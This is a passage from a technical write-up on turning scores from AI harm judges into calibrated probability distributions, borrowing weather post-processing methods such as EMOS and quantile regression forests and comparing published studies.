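For pressure, the average CRPS was 3.32 for climatology, 1.66 for the ensemble after bias correction, 1.61 for the raw ensemble and 1.39 for EMOS. The typical error of the central forecast fell from 2.73 millibars for the raw ensemble mean to 2.48 for EMOS. In 28% of the pressure forecasts, the EMOS interval was narrower than the range of the five raw forecasts. On one day at Hope Airport in British Columbia, for instance, the raw forecasts ran from 1003.7 to 1016.8 millibars, while the EMOS interval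 ran from 1007.3 to 1011.9 and contained the observation.

Most of this improvement can't have come from the ensemble's spread. In the pressure fits, d was mostly negligible. Over the 40 days behind the Hope Airport forecast, the correlation between the ensemble's variance and its squared error was only 0.11. This is encouraging for applying EMOS to judge scores, since it can apparently help a good deal even where disagreement is a weak predictor of error.

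The ensemble's record contains about 157 pressure observations a day, so a 40-day fit had roughly 6,000 cases to estimate eight coefficients. Neighbouring stations have similar errors on the same day, which makes the effective number of cases much smaller, but a developer with 300 labels still has far less data.

### Why subtracting a constant fails

*FUSE* shows why the mean needs a slope as well as a shift. The judge's harm scores averaged 18.4 points above the experts', but the median gap was 31.7 points for answers that most experts called safe, 25.5 for borderline ones and 2.3 for unsafe ones. Subtracting 18.4 from every judge score would leave the typical safe answer about 13 points too high and the typical unsafe one about 16 points too low.

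The same judge also scored fifty conversations for how well a model resisted pressure to help, with higher scores meaning safer behaviour. The median gap was 3.5 points for safe conversations and 46.0 for unsafe ones. Subtracting the average gap of 23.8 would still make the typical unsafe conversation look 22 points safer than the experts rated it. In both tasks, a constant correction understates the harm of the worst items.

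Gaps like these don't give b directly, because they group the items by the experts' verdict, which nobody has when the prediction is due. Suppose a judge's score is 3 plus half the human severity, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1.5. If human severities have a standard deviation of 2.5, the regression of labels on scores has a slope of 0.82, rather than the 2 that would undo the halving, because part of any high score is noise. For the resistance scores, *FUSE* also groups the gaps by the judge's own verdict, which is available in time. The gap is 17 points for conversations the judge called safe, 31 for borderline ones and 40 for unsafe ones. The experts' scores thus fall faster than the judge's, which suggests a slope above 1.

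On the harm scale, 95% of the differences between judge and experts should lie between −14 and +50, which implies a standard deviation of about 16 points around the average gap. No straight line would remove this scatter, so EMOS includes the part that the slope can't explain in the variance.

The gap can also depend on which model wrote the answer. The judge in *FUSE*, GPT-4o mini, scored harm answers from GPT models 7.9 points above the average of five other judges, compared with 1.4 to 2.6 points for other model families. EMOS can account for this by fitting a separate intercept *a* for each family and sharing the other coefficients across families. The fifty labelled answers would be too few to estimate many more coefficients than that.

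### Separate weights for different judges

Different models can each have their own weight in the predicted mean, while exchangeable members share one weight through their group's average:

$$\mu=a+b_1\bar x_1+b_2\bar x_2+\dots+b_K\bar x_K$$

Three models sampled five times each then need four coefficients for the mean instead of 16. In *Statistical post-processing of dual-resolution ensemble forecasts*, Baran, Leutbecher and colleagues (2018) used this form to combine forecasts from a detailed and a coarser version of the European Centre's model. They also tried giving each group's variance its own coefficient, but the forecast scores didn't differ significantly, so they kept one pooled variance.

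A pooled variance is less suitable for judges, because repeated samples from one judge can vary much less than scores from different judges, and for different reasons. It seems better to average each judge's samples, adjust each average to the human scale, and compute the spread from the adjusted averages.

Weights become unstable when ensemble members are nearly copies of one another. For the Hope Airport forecast, the five pressure weights were 0.38, 0.36, −0.16, 0.01 and 0.29. The first, third and fourth members started from analyses by the same American centre, and their forecasts correlated at 0.93 to 0.97. Taken literally, the negative weight means that a higher pressure forecast from the third member should lower the prediction. Gneiting and colleagues therefore also tested a version that sets negative weights to zero, recomputes the ensemble variance from the remaining members and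 refits until no weights are negative. This version kept the first, second and fifth members, with weights of 0.31, 0.31 and 0.25, and forecast exactly as well as the original over the whole test.

This may be less of a problem for judges than for weather models. Suppose there are two judges and 200 labels, one judge's scores have a standard deviation of 2.5, and the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error of that judge's weight is about 0.05 if its scores correlate at 0.5 with the other judge's, and 0.14 if they correlate at 0.95. Mukherjee and colleagues measured average correlations between judges of 0.35 to 0.53. Severity scores might correlate more strongly on a set of answers that ranges from harmless to appalling.

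Equal weights made the Washington scores up to 7% worse. That difference justifies separate weights when there are thousands of cases, but with a few hundred labels, estimating the extra coefficients could easily add as much error as it removes. A cautious developer would start with equal weights on the adjusted scores and fit separate weights only if they improve predictions for held-out items.

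### Scales with ends

A normal distribution gives some probability to values outside the severity scale. If all five judges score an item 1, the invented coefficients give a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.10, which puts 39% of the probability below zero. The two standard repairs are censoring, which moves that 39% to exactly 0, and truncation, which deletes it and scales up the rest so that the total is 1.

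| Version | Chance of exactly 0 | Mean | Chance of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | none (39% is below 0) | 0.30 | 0.7% |
| Censored | 39% | 0.60 | 0.7% |
| Truncated | none | 0.99 | 1.1% |

The table keeps the coefficients fixed to show the difference. In practice the developer would refit them, and they would shift to compensate. Censoring suits labels that are often exactly 0, such as single ratings of harmless answers. Truncation suits a mean over many raters, which comes close to 0 but seldom reaches it. The same choice applies to scores of 10 at the upper end.

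Wind speed can't be negative either. In *Operational convection-permitting COSMO/ICON ensemble predictions at observation sites (CIENS)*, Lerch, Schulz and colleagues (2025) forecast wind gusts in Germany 12 hours ahead with a logistic distribution truncated at zero. They fitted it to data from 2010 to 2020 and tested it on data from 2021 to 2023. The average CRPS fell from 1.120 for the raw 20-member ensemble to 0.972. Intervals meant to contain 90.5% of the observations contained 92.0% of them, compared with 67.9% for the ensemble's own range.

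Their formula for the width would need changing for judges because it uses the logarithm of the spread, which is undefined when the spread is zero. Twenty wind forecasts are practically never identical, but judges who score in whole numbers often give the same score. Lakatos (2026), in *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts*, instead sets the standard deviation to c² + d²s. Both this formula and the original one, which sets the variance to c + ds², remain valid when the judges agree.

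*crch 1.2-2*, by Zeileis, Messner and Stauffer, is free software for fitting censored and truncated models with limits at one or both ends. It also offers Student-t distributions, whose longer tails give more probability to large errors and so better allow for items on which all the judges are badly wrong. For the five-judge item, a t distribution with four degrees of freedom and the same variance gives a 3.0% probability of a severity of 7 or more, close to the normal distribution's 3.4%. For 9 or more, it gives 0.55%, compared with the normal distribution's 0.08%.

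### Scales with steps

Censoring and truncation still treat severity as continuous, with a step from 2 to 3 the same size as one from 8 to 9. Raters may not use the scale that way. Ordered logistic regression avoids the assumption by estimating where each step lies:

$$P(y\le k)=\Lambda\left(\frac{\theta_k-\mu}{\sigma}\right),\qquad \Lambda(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The cut-points θ₀ < θ₁ < … < θ₉ divide a hidden continuous scale into the 11 ratings from 0 to 10. The location μ depends on the mean of the panel's scores, and the width σ depends on their spread.

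Weather services have the same problem with cloud cover, which observers usually report in eighths of the sky, giving nine ordered classes. *Machine learning for total cloud cover prediction* (Baran, Lerch and colleagues, 2020) tested an ordered logistic model at 3,330 weather stations, fitting it separately at each station to data from the same season of the past five years. The model used the averages and variance of the forecasts, along with the shares of ensemble members that predicted a clear or a fully covered sky. The equivalents for a panel would be the shares of judges scoring 0 and 10. For the first seven days ahead, the model had the lowest CRPS of all the methods tested, and its calibration histograms were almost flat.

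That model treated the ensemble's variance as one more predictor of μ, which is not enough for judges. A predictor in μ slides the whole distribution up or down, so it can't make very low and very high ratings more likely at the same time. Spread in σ can. With μ at 4.26 and the cut-points halfway between whole numbers, widening the distribution raises both ends:

| σ | Chance of 2 or less | Chance of 7 or more |
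|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5.1% | 2.3% |
| 1.2 | 18.7% | 13.4% |

This could explain why earlier weather studies found no improvement from adding the ensemble's spread to a related logistic model. In *Heteroscedastic Extended Logistic Regression for Postprocessing of Ensemble Guidance*, Messner, Mayr and colleagues (2014) asked whether the spread contained no information or had only been put in the wrong part of the formula. Their heteroscedastic version lets the width vary and is included in the *crch* package.

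Ordered models need many labels because each boundary between ratings adds a coefficient. *A Composite-Loss Graph Neural Network for the Multivariate Post-Processing of Ensemble Weather* (2025) describes one for visibility with 84 cut-points. An 11-point severity scale needs ten, plus one coefficient each for the panel's mean and spread, and the highest cut-points depend on very few items. If 2% of 300 labels are 9 or 10, six items determine where 9 begins. A developer can merge rare ratings, or make the cut-points a linear function of the ratings, which replaces ten coefficients with two. The second option assumes equal steps between ratings again, so the model is close to a rounded version of ordinary EMOS. It is probably the only practical option on a scale of 0 to 100.

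### Testing whether the spread helps

To test formally whether disagreement among the judges predicts error, a developer can fit EMOS twice, once with d free and once with d fixed at 0, and compare the CRPS of the two versions on items that neither fit has used. When there are few labels, cross-validation makes better use of them. The developer splits the items into ten parts, predicts each part with both versions fitted to the other nine, and averages the item-by-item differences in CRPS.

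The gain in CRPS will be small even if the spread predicts the error size perfectly. In the example with error sizes of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, a forecaster who knew the right size for every item would have a CRPS only about 4% lower than one who used the best single width. The tail probabilities differ far more. For the chance of a label 2.74 points above the prediction, a constant width with the right average variance gives 0.6% for every item, while the true probabilities for the three error sizes are practically zero, 0.3% and 3.4%. So the comparison should include the Brier score at the threshold the developer cares about.

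As in the grouping test, d can look useful merely because spread and error both shrink near the ends of the scale. Adding a term proportional to x̄(10 − x̄) to the variance in both fits removes most of that effect. Near-duplicate members can also hide d's real usefulness. In the Washington pressure forecasts, d was mostly negligible with all five members but mostly above zero once the refitting dropped the redundant ones.

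If d brings no clear gain, the developer should leave it at 0. The predicted distribution then has the same width whether or not the judges agree.

### Too few labels

EMOS fits its training items better than new ones, and the difference grows with the number of coefficients. In an ordinary regression with p coefficients for the mean and n labels, the variance of the errors is about 1 − p/n times its true value on the training items and about 1 + p/n times its true value on new ones. With five separate weights and an intercept fitted to 50 labels, these factors are 0.88 and 1.12. The predicted standard deviation is then about 11% too small for new items, and 80% intervals contain the label only 74% of the time. In the Washington data, the distributions were also too narrow when the training period was shorter than 30 days.

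The problem almost disappears with four coefficients and 300 labels, but it returns if the developer fits every type of harm separately. Weather services face the same choice between one fit for all stations and one per station. Lakatos describes a compromise, which is to group stations with similar forecasts or errors and fit each group together. A station without observations gets the coefficients of the group it most resembles. The developer could likewise use a similar group's coefficients for a new type of harm until it has labels, though nobody can know beforehand whether the judges' errors on it will resemble their errors on that group.

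### Outcomes with two peaks

EMOS always predicts a distribution with a single peak. Suppose five judges score an item 2, 2, 3, 8 and 8 because the rubric doesn't say whether fictional instructions count as harmful. The scores have a mean of 4.6 and a variance of 9.8, so with the invented coefficients the prediction has a mean of 3.54 and a standard deviation of 3.0. It gives a 34% probability to ratings of 4 to 6, which no judge chose, and 16% to ratings of 7 or more. If human raters split the way the judges did, the true figures would be 0% and 40%.

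Gneiting and colleagues thought that predicting only one peak was unlikely to matter much with five weather forecasts, since so few can hardly reveal two peaks. Five judges who split over a rule are stronger evidence of two peaks, because their explanations often show why they split. Ordered logistic regression doesn't solve the problem, since its cut-points are the same for every item. If the target is the mean of a large rater pool, there may be no problem, because a pool split between 2 and 8 has a mean in between, and one peak describes the uncertainty about that mean well enough. If the target is a single rater's verdict, the developer can clarify the rubric or use a method that can predict two peaks.

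## Fitting a quantile regression forest to judge scores

A quantile regression forest (QRF) can predict two peaks because it doesn't assume any shape for the distribution. It finds labelled items that resemble the new one and uses the distribution of their labels as its prediction. If judges score a new item 2, 2, 3, 8 and 8, and raters gave earlier items with similar splits either a 2 or an 8, the predicted distribution has peaks at 2 and 8. The forest can also use information other than the scores, such as the kind of harm. But it needs more labels than EMOS, because it learns from examples the patterns that EMOS builds into its formula.

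### How the forest turns labels into probabilities

A decision tree sorts items by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the panel mean is above 5. The groups at the end are called leaves, and items in the same leaf count as similar. Meinshausen's algorithm grows many trees and pools the labels in their leaves:

1. Draw a random sample of the labelled items with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
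2. Pick a few of the inputs at random. Among all possible thresholds on those inputs, choose the one that splits the items into two groups whose labels vary least around their own averages.
3. Split each group again in the same way, with a new random choice of inputs, until further splits would make the groups too small. Store every label in each final group.
4. Repeat the first three steps to grow many trees, typically 1,000.
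5. Send the new item down each tree to a leaf. Within a tree, the labels in that leaf share a weight of 1 equally, and all other labels get 0.
6. Average each label's weight over the trees.

An ordinary random forest stores only the average label of each leaf. Keeping all the labels gives a whole distribution:

$$w_i(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k}\frac{\mathbf{1}\{i\in L_t(x)\}}{|L_t(x)|},\qquad \hat F(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{y_i\le y\}$$

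Here x stands for the new item's inputs, k is the number of trees, and L_t(x) is the leaf that the item reaches in tree t. The weight of labelled item i is w_i(x), and F̂ is the predicted probability that severity is at most y. The 90% quantile is the lowest severity at which F̂ reaches 0.9. All the quantiles come from the same weights, so a higher quantile can never fall below a lower one. This can happen when a developer fits a separate regression for each quantile.

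### The five-judge item again

Take the item that five judges scored 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7, and suppose that a forest of only three trees sends it to leaves with these invented labels:

| Severity | Leaf {3, 4, 5, 8} | Leaf {4, 5} | Leaf {4, 4, 6, 9} | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/12 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2/4 | 5/12 |
| 5 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 3/12 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
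| 8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/12 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/12 |

The probability that severity is at least 7 is the total weight on 8 and 9, which is 2/12, or 16.7%. The median is 4 and the 90% quantile is 8. EMOS gave 6.7% for a whole-number rating of 7 or more, but the difference is not meaningful because both examples use invented numbers.

The distribution gives no probability to 7, surely because there are so few labels, and none to 10, because no label in the three leaves is above 9. If the leaves contain ten different items, their unequal weights give an effective sample size of about nine, so the 16.7% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. More trees would smooth the weights but wouldn't add any labels.

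As a shortcut, the R version described in Meinshausen and Heinze's *Package {quantregForest}* stores one randomly chosen label per leaf. With 1,000 trees, this amounts to 1,000 random draws from the distribution, which adds a standard error of 0.3 percentage points to a probability of 1%. This error is tolerable for most purposes, but a developer interested in rare severities should grow more trees. Zillow's *Quantile Regression Forests Prediction Intervals* shows how to compute intervals in Python.

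### How large the leaves should be

The minimum leaf size controls how closely past items must resemble the new one. If every leaf held all the labels, every new item would get the same distribution, while tiny leaves make each prediction depend on a handful of labels. The weight formula caps each label's weight at one divided by the smallest leaf size, so leaves of at least ten items guarantee that a prediction uses the equivalent of ten labels or more.

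With 300 labels and at least ten in each leaf, a tree has at most 30 leaves. That allows only about five questions per item, so a single tree can't use many inputs at once.

Meinshausen proves that the forest's distribution approaches the true one as the number of labels grows, provided that the number of items in each leaf also grows while their share of the total shrinks. The proof doesn't establish how many labels are enough. Meinshausen used leaves of more than ten items and found that other sizes made little difference, whereas *Statistical post-processing of wind speed forecasts using convolutional neural networks* (2020) names leaf size and the amount of randomness as the most important settings. A developer can compare several leaf sizes without setting labels aside, because each random sample omits about 37% of the items and the trees grown without an item can predict its label.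 Near-duplicates, such as two answers from the same conversation, would make the forest seem more accurate than it is unless they are included or omitted together.

Meinshausen tested quantile regression forests on five datasets about as small as a developer's might be. In the housing data, 496 of 506 prices fell inside their 95% intervals. In the fuel data, which covered 51 American states and districts, 46 of the 51 values did. Each tree in the fuel test had only about 41 training cases and therefore at most three leaves. A forest can apparently be roughly calibrated with a few dozen labels, but its intervals can hardly be narrow. None of the rival methods did significantly better on any of the five datasets, though EMOS wasn't among them.

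### A judge that fails in one category

Suppose judge A gave eight labelled items a score of 7 or more. Four concern violence and have human labels of 7, 8, 8 and 9. The other four contain medical advice and have human labels of 2, 4, 5 and 9. Judge A's high scores evidently predict high human labels much more reliably for violence than for medical advice.

A tree can discover this when it looks for its next split:

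1. The eight labels average 6.5, and their squared distances from that average add up to 46.
2. Splitting by category gives averages of 8 and 5. The squared distances from these add up to 2 + 26 = 28.
3. If no other available split gets below 28, the tree splits by category.

A new item about violence with a high score from judge A then gets the labels 7, 8, 8 and 9, so its chance of a severity of at least 8 is 75%. A medical item with the same score gets the labels 2, 4, 5 and 9, so its chance is 25%. Further splits could divide the medical items by another judge's scores.

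Basic EMOS can't make this distinction because its only inputs are the panel's mean and variance, so two items with the same scores get the same distribution. A developer could add separate coefficients for medical advice, but would first have to suspect a problem there. A forest could find errors that depend on the type of stereotype, like those reported in *StereoTales*, without the developer suspecting them first.

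The forest can miss differences that affect only the width of the distribution. Suppose raters give four spam messages a 5 each and four satirical posts 2, 4, 6 and 8. Both groups average 5, so the squared distances from the mean add up to 20 with or without a split by category. The split therefore doesn't improve the fit, and if the tree leaves the groups together, the forest predicts the same distribution for both. Generalised random forests address this by choosing splits that separate quantiles. Rasp and Lerch (2018) tried one on temperature forecasts in *Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts*, but it did no better than the standard forest.

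### Inputs and shortcuts

A forest accepts almost any fact about an item that is available when the prediction is due. These inputs seem the most useful for severity:

| Input | What the forest could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Each judge's score | Which judge is informative for which items |
| Panel mean and spread | The general level of harm, and whether disagreement goes with larger errors |
| Harm category | Errors confined to one kind of harm |
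| Language | Judges that are less accurate outside English |
| Length of the output | Harmful details that judges overlook in long answers |
| Type of system | Different risks from a chatbot and an agent that can run commands |

Repeated samples from one judge are exchangeable, so they should enter as an average and a spread, or in order from lowest to highest.

Inputs other than the scores could help most with mistakes that all the judges share. In *Calibrated ensemble forecasts of the height of new snow* (Evin, Lafaysse and colleagues, 2021), forests improved the raw forecasts especially when these had missed a snowfall completely, often because they predicted rain. In those cases, the forests relied on the forecasts of wind, temperature and humidity. If all the judges give a 1 to answers that raters find dangerous, the scores alone can't reveal the problem, but the combination of category,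 language and length might, as long as the forest has labelled examples of the mistake to learn from.

Adding inputs indiscriminately can make the forest's predictions worse. Schulz and Lerch (2021), in *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts*, gave a forest the average ensemble forecast for each of about 60 weather variables besides gusts. When they added the spreads as well, the predicted distributions became too wide and scored worse. They suspect that some splits had only irrelevant inputs to choose from. If four of 24 inputs are useful and each split chooses from eight picked at random, about one split in six has no useful input available. With four useful inputs out of eight and three available per split, it is one in 14. Meinshausen's forests still performed well when a shuffled, and therefore useless, copy of each real input was added, so a few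 doubtful inputs are probably harmless.

A bigger danger is that the forest learns a shortcut, meaning a pattern in the labelled items that doesn't hold in use. Suppose a company labels 200 English answers chosen at random and 40 Polish ones that users complained about. If half the Polish answers are severe, the forest may learn to treat Polish itself as a sign of severe harm. Conversely, if none of the labelled answers in a language are severe, the forest may predict too little risk for every new answer in that language.

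Sampling weights prevent part of this problem, though they can't correct a sample that contains only complaints. In the earlier example, allowed outputs had a weight of 50 and blocked ones a weight of 10, so a leaf with an allowed output labelled 3 and a blocked one labelled 8 should give the 8 a sixth of the weight instead of half.

The developer can use Rasp and Lerch's shuffling test to measure how much the forest relies on an input. The developer shuffles that input's values among the held-out items, predicts again and measures how much the CRPS gets worse. The test can mislead when inputs duplicate each other, as the panel mean and the judges' scores do, because the forest can get the same information from another input. It also can't distinguish a shortcut from a real pattern. To tell them apart, the developer can hold out every item in one language or from one system and check whether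 the forest predicts those items better with or without the suspicious input.

### Forests and EMOS in weather trials

Taillardat and colleagues tested forests on surface temperature and wind speed 3 to 54 hours ahead and reported that the forests outperformed EMOS. For temperature at Lyon, however, a forest given only temperature forecasts did slightly worse than EMOS.

Two German trials show more clearly how the result depends on data and inputs. Rasp and Lerch predicted temperature 48 hours ahead at 537 stations from the European Centre's 50-member ensemble. They fitted a separate forest for each station, using the mean and spread of 18 forecast variables as inputs. They trained the forests first on 2015 alone and then on 2007 to 2015, and tested both versions on 2016. Schulz and Lerch predicted wind gusts up to 21 hours ahead at 175 stations from a 20-member ensemble. They trained a separate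 forest for each station and forecast hour on data from December 2010 to the end of 2015, and also tested on 2016.

Both trials included boosted EMOS, a version of EMOS that can use many inputs. It starts with all coefficients at zero, repeatedly adjusts the one that most improves the fit, and stops before adding the less useful inputs. The table gives the average CRPS in degrees for temperature and in metres per second for gusts.

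| Trial | Training days per forest | Raw ensemble | EMOS | Boosted EMOS | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, one year | about 340 | 1.16 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Temperature, nine years | about 3,000 | 1.16 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Wind gusts, five years | up to 1,850 | 1.33 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

With one year of data, the forest did worse than EMOS even though it had many more inputs. Adding eight more years of data greatly improved the forest but didn't change the score of plain EMOS. Rasp and Lerch think the forest did poorly with one year of data because it can't predict temperatures outside the range of its training data.

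For gusts, the forest was significantly better than plain EMOS in 90% of the combinations of station and forecast hour, and significantly worse in 1%. It was mainly sharper: its intervals with a nominal coverage of 90.5% contained 91.4% of the observations and averaged 5.4 metres per second wide, compared with 92.5% and 5.9 for plain EMOS. But plain EMOS used only the gust forecasts. Against boosted EMOS, the forest was significantly better in 35% of the combinations and significantly worse in 33%. Most of its advantage over plain EMOS therefore seems to come from its extra inputs, as it did at Lyon.

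Neural networks did better still, with a CRPS of 0.78 for temperature when trained on nine years of data, and 0.84 for gusts. But they were trained on all the stations together, with 1.6 million cases for temperature, so their better scores aren't much help to a developer with a few hundred labels.

These figures suggest starting with EMOS when there are only a few hundred labels and trying a forest when there are a thousand or more, plus inputs that plausibly matter. This cutoff is a rough guess. Consecutive days at one weather station resemble each other, so 340 of them hold less information than 340 outputs chosen at random, but human labels are much noisier than thermometer readings. If judges fail badly in one common category, a forest could be worthwhile with fewer labels. The developer can choose between the methods by fitting both and comparing their CRPS, and their Brier scores at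 the threshold for severe harm, on held-out items.

### Severities missing from the leaves

The French weather service uses forests in its daily operations. *Distributional Regression U-Nets for the Postprocessing of Precipitation Ensemble Forecasts* (2024) lists three limitations: separate forests can give inconsistent forecasts for different places, they use a lot of memory, and they can't extrapolate. Only the third matters much for a single forest with a few hundred labels.

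The forest bases each prediction only on the labels in the item's own leaves. If six of 300 labels are 9 or 10, many new items will share no leaf with any of them, and the forest will give a 9 or 10 a probability of exactly zero. A labelled set can in principle cover the whole severity scale, because the scale stops at 10, whereas a weather record can always miss more extreme values. Schulz and Lerch found a related weakness for their rarest events, gusts above 30 metres per second. All the corrected forecasts became less skilful for these gusts, and the forest and boosted EMOS were among the worst affected, though they still beat climatology.

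One remedy is to fit a linear regression first and train the forest on the regression's errors, as *Statistical post-processing of wind speed forecasts using convolutional neural networks* does. Suppose the regression predicts a severity of 7 for a new item, and the item's leaves contain past errors of −2, 0, +1 and +3. The predicted severities are then 5, 7, 8 and 10, even if no similar item had a label of 10. Any value above 10 would count as 10. Other versions of the forest fit a smooth curve to the labels in the leaves, and this curve can extend the distribution beyond the highest label.

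### Random forests that predict evaluation scores

The closest published use with language models is in *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks* (Hsu, Braylan and colleagues, 2025). Llama 3.2 11B answered each prompt three times, on tasks such as summarising, translation and programming. A random forest then predicted each answer's evaluation score, from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval. The forest used one input at a time, such as how closely the three answers agreed or the model's stated confidence. Most of the actual scores came from automatic measures, including an AI judge that could compare the answer with a reference.

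Agreement among the three answers was the best input, with a root-mean-square error of 0.14. For comparison, the researchers showed a language model up to 16 scored examples and asked it to predict both the score and a 95% interval. Its error was 0.22 to 0.23, and its intervals contained the actual score only about half the time. So a model fitted to one simple input did better than a judge asked to estimate its own uncertainty.

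Sixteen training examples seem to be too few for the error to level off, although Hsu and colleagues conclude that they are enough. With agreement as the input, the average error fell from 0.17 with 16 examples to 0.14 with the full training sets of roughly 850 to 9,000 examples. A forest that has to learn how several judges behave across many categories also needs far more labels than a forest with one input.

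In one test, a forest predicted human ratings of GPT-4's answers using only stated confidence. Its error was 0.26, compared with 0.32 to 0.34 for the language model's own predictions. None of the tests concerned harm, but on a severity scale of 0 to 10, an error of 0.26 would correspond to 2.6 points.

The forest's intervals were much too narrow. On average, the 95% intervals contained 79% of the scores with the best input and only 5% with the worst. Hsu and colleagues attribute this largely to the random forest, since another tree-based method, XGBoost, had better coverage but did worse on other measures. The intervals were too narrow probably because they estimated the variance from differences between the trees' predictions, whereas a quantile regression forest uses the outcomes in the leaves.

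In the three-leaf example, the leaves have average labels of 5, 4.5 and 5.75, with a standard deviation of 0.6, while the weighted labels have a standard deviation of 1.7. A normal curve with the smaller standard deviation would put the chance of a severity of 7 or more at 0.1% instead of 16.7%. Differences between trees show how uncertain the average is, and they shrink as labels accumulate, even if the labels vary as much as before. With an input that takes only a few values, such as the number of distinct meanings among three answers, the trees can agree almost perfectly, which probably explains the 5% coverage. Before using any random forest software for severity, a developer should therefore check that its intervals come from the labels in the leaves.

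## Comparing other calibration methods and their need for labels

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of EMOS or a quantile regression forest on AI judges of harm. One could exist under another name, since some statisticians call EMOS nonhomogeneous regression. The closest experiments use human labels to correct judges' scores in other ways, and almost all concern the quality of answers instead of harm. Some of these methods return only an adjusted score, some return an interval, and only a few return a full predictive distribution. A recent project by Steindl and colleagues, cited by Subasic and colleagues, has a similar aim and trains models to match the distribution of annotators' labels for each item.

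### Quantile matching

Subasic and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of methods that return an adjusted score. Four judges, including GPT-5 and Kimi K3, scored five collections of answers, summaries and dialogues that people had rated from 1 to 5. The researchers fitted each method on 70% of the items and tested it on the rest. Quantile matching performed best overall. The table gives the median results for four of the methods, with the raw judge's figures calculated from the reported improvements.

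| Method | Mean absolute error | Distance between overall distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | about 0.77 | about 0.36 |
| Quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Average label of items with similar judge scores | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Linear regression | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Isotonic regression (best-fitting curve that never falls) | 0.57 | 0.40 |

The last column measures how far the adjusted scores would have to move, on average, for their overall distribution to match that of the human scores. Quantile matching does best here because it minimises this distance by design. Isotonic regression seems to do worse than the raw judge because its predictions vary less than the labels. They should vary less when a judge's scores are only weakly related to the labels, since the best single guess for most items is then close to the average. With a correlation of 0.5, the predictions of a linear regression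 have half the labels' standard deviation. The width of a predictive distribution accounts for the missing variation.

Quantile matching compares two lists of scores and ignores which judge score belongs to which human score. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, criticises it for this. An invented example shows what can happen. Raters give 20 of 100 answers an 8 and the other 80 a 2. A broken judge picks 20 answers at random, gives them a 9 and gives the rest a 4. Quantile matching turns every 9 into an 8 and every 4 into a 2, so the adjusted scores have exactly the same distribution as the human ones. On average, the answers fall into these groups:

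| | Human rating 8 | Human rating 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted score 8 | 4 | 16 |
| Adjusted score 2 | 16 | 64 |

An answer is severe 20% of the time whether its adjusted score is 8 or 2. The mean absolute error is 1.92, compared with 1.2 for predicting a 2 every time. A regression on the same labels would have a slope close to zero and give every answer nearly the same prediction. Worse, if the developer tested a new system that never produced a severe answer, the broken judge would still report that 20% of the system's answers were severe.

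Morandi also suggests that quantile matching could turn a high judge score into a low adjusted one. It can't do so relative to other items, because it preserves their order. The problem is that it relies fully on the judge's order, however weak the evidence for it. The judges in Subasic and colleagues' data were informative enough that this raised the average error only slightly. Linear regression was also at a disadvantage on that measure, because it minimises squared errors instead of absolute ones.

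### A linear correction and a neural network

Morandi tested a closer relative of EMOS. For a judge's score j, the predicted human rating follows a normal distribution:

$$y\sim\mathcal{N}(\alpha+\beta j,\;\sigma^2)$$

This is EMOS for a single judge with d fixed at 0, so it returns a full distribution with the same width for every item. The Bayesian fit starts from a loose assumption that α is near 0 and β is near 1, then updates both using the labels.

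The rival method was a neural flow, a small neural network that moves each judge score along a smooth path to a predicted rating. It returns an adjusted score and a rough measure of uncertainty. Morandi fitted both methods with 100 and with 1,500 labels and tested them on 200 other answers. The labels were GPT-4's scores, and the judge scores came from a formula that shifted, compressed and bent the GPT-4 scores and added noise, so neither matched what a developer would have.

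| Method | Labels | Mean absolute error | Correlation with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | none | 0.738 | 0.896 |
| Linear correction | 100 | 0.356 | 0.896 |
| Linear correction | 1,500 | 0.359 | 0.896 |
| Neural flow | 100 | 0.340 | 0.917 |
| Neural flow | 1,500 | 0.320 | 0.922 |

Increasing the number of labels from 100 to 1,500 barely improved the linear correction, because 100 are enough to estimate a straight line. Morandi repeated this comparison with 50 random draws of the noise and the test items, and the average error was 0.387 with 100 labels and 0.384 with 1,500.

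Morandi recommends the linear correction for 50 to 100 labels and the flow for about 1,000 or more. The recommendation for 50 to 100 labels seems weakly supported, since with 100 labels the flow already had the smaller error and the linear correction was better only at matching the overall distribution of scores. However, the flow's figures come from a single run, and the formula for the judge included a bend that no straight line can fit. The bend favoured the flow, and a real judge's bias may be closer to linear.

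For severity, the uncertainty estimates matter more. Morandi estimates the flow's uncertainty by repeating each prediction 40 times with random parts of the network switched off. With 1,500 labels, the repeated predictions had an average standard deviation of 0.022, which is far too small given the typical error of 0.320. Hsu and colleagues' random forest had the same fault. Morandi suggests using this estimate only to decide which items people should review first. The linear correction gives a much better uncertainty estimate. Its σ of 0.47 implies an average absolute error of about 0.37, close to the observed 0.36.

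Morandi also describes a version of the linear correction for several rubrics, which pulls each rubric's coefficients towards the overall average, although the experiment covered only one rubric. A developer could use the same idea for harm categories with few labels. Suppose the judges score 0.6 points too high overall, but five labels on medical advice suggest that they score 1.4 points too low there. If the true corrections vary between categories with a standard deviation of 1, and single labels miss the corrected score by 1.5, the five labels deserve a weight of

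$$\frac{1}{1+1.5^2/5}=0.69$$

The correction for medical advice is then −0.6 + 0.69 × 2.0 = +0.8 points. If 50 labels showed the same difference, the weight would be 0.96 and the correction would be +1.3 points.

### Isotonic distributional regression

Isotonic distributional regression returns a full distribution without assuming a straight line or a normal curve. It assumes only that a higher panel score never makes it less likely that severity reaches any given threshold. Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues used it to turn the European Centre's single forecast into distributions. The method works as follows:

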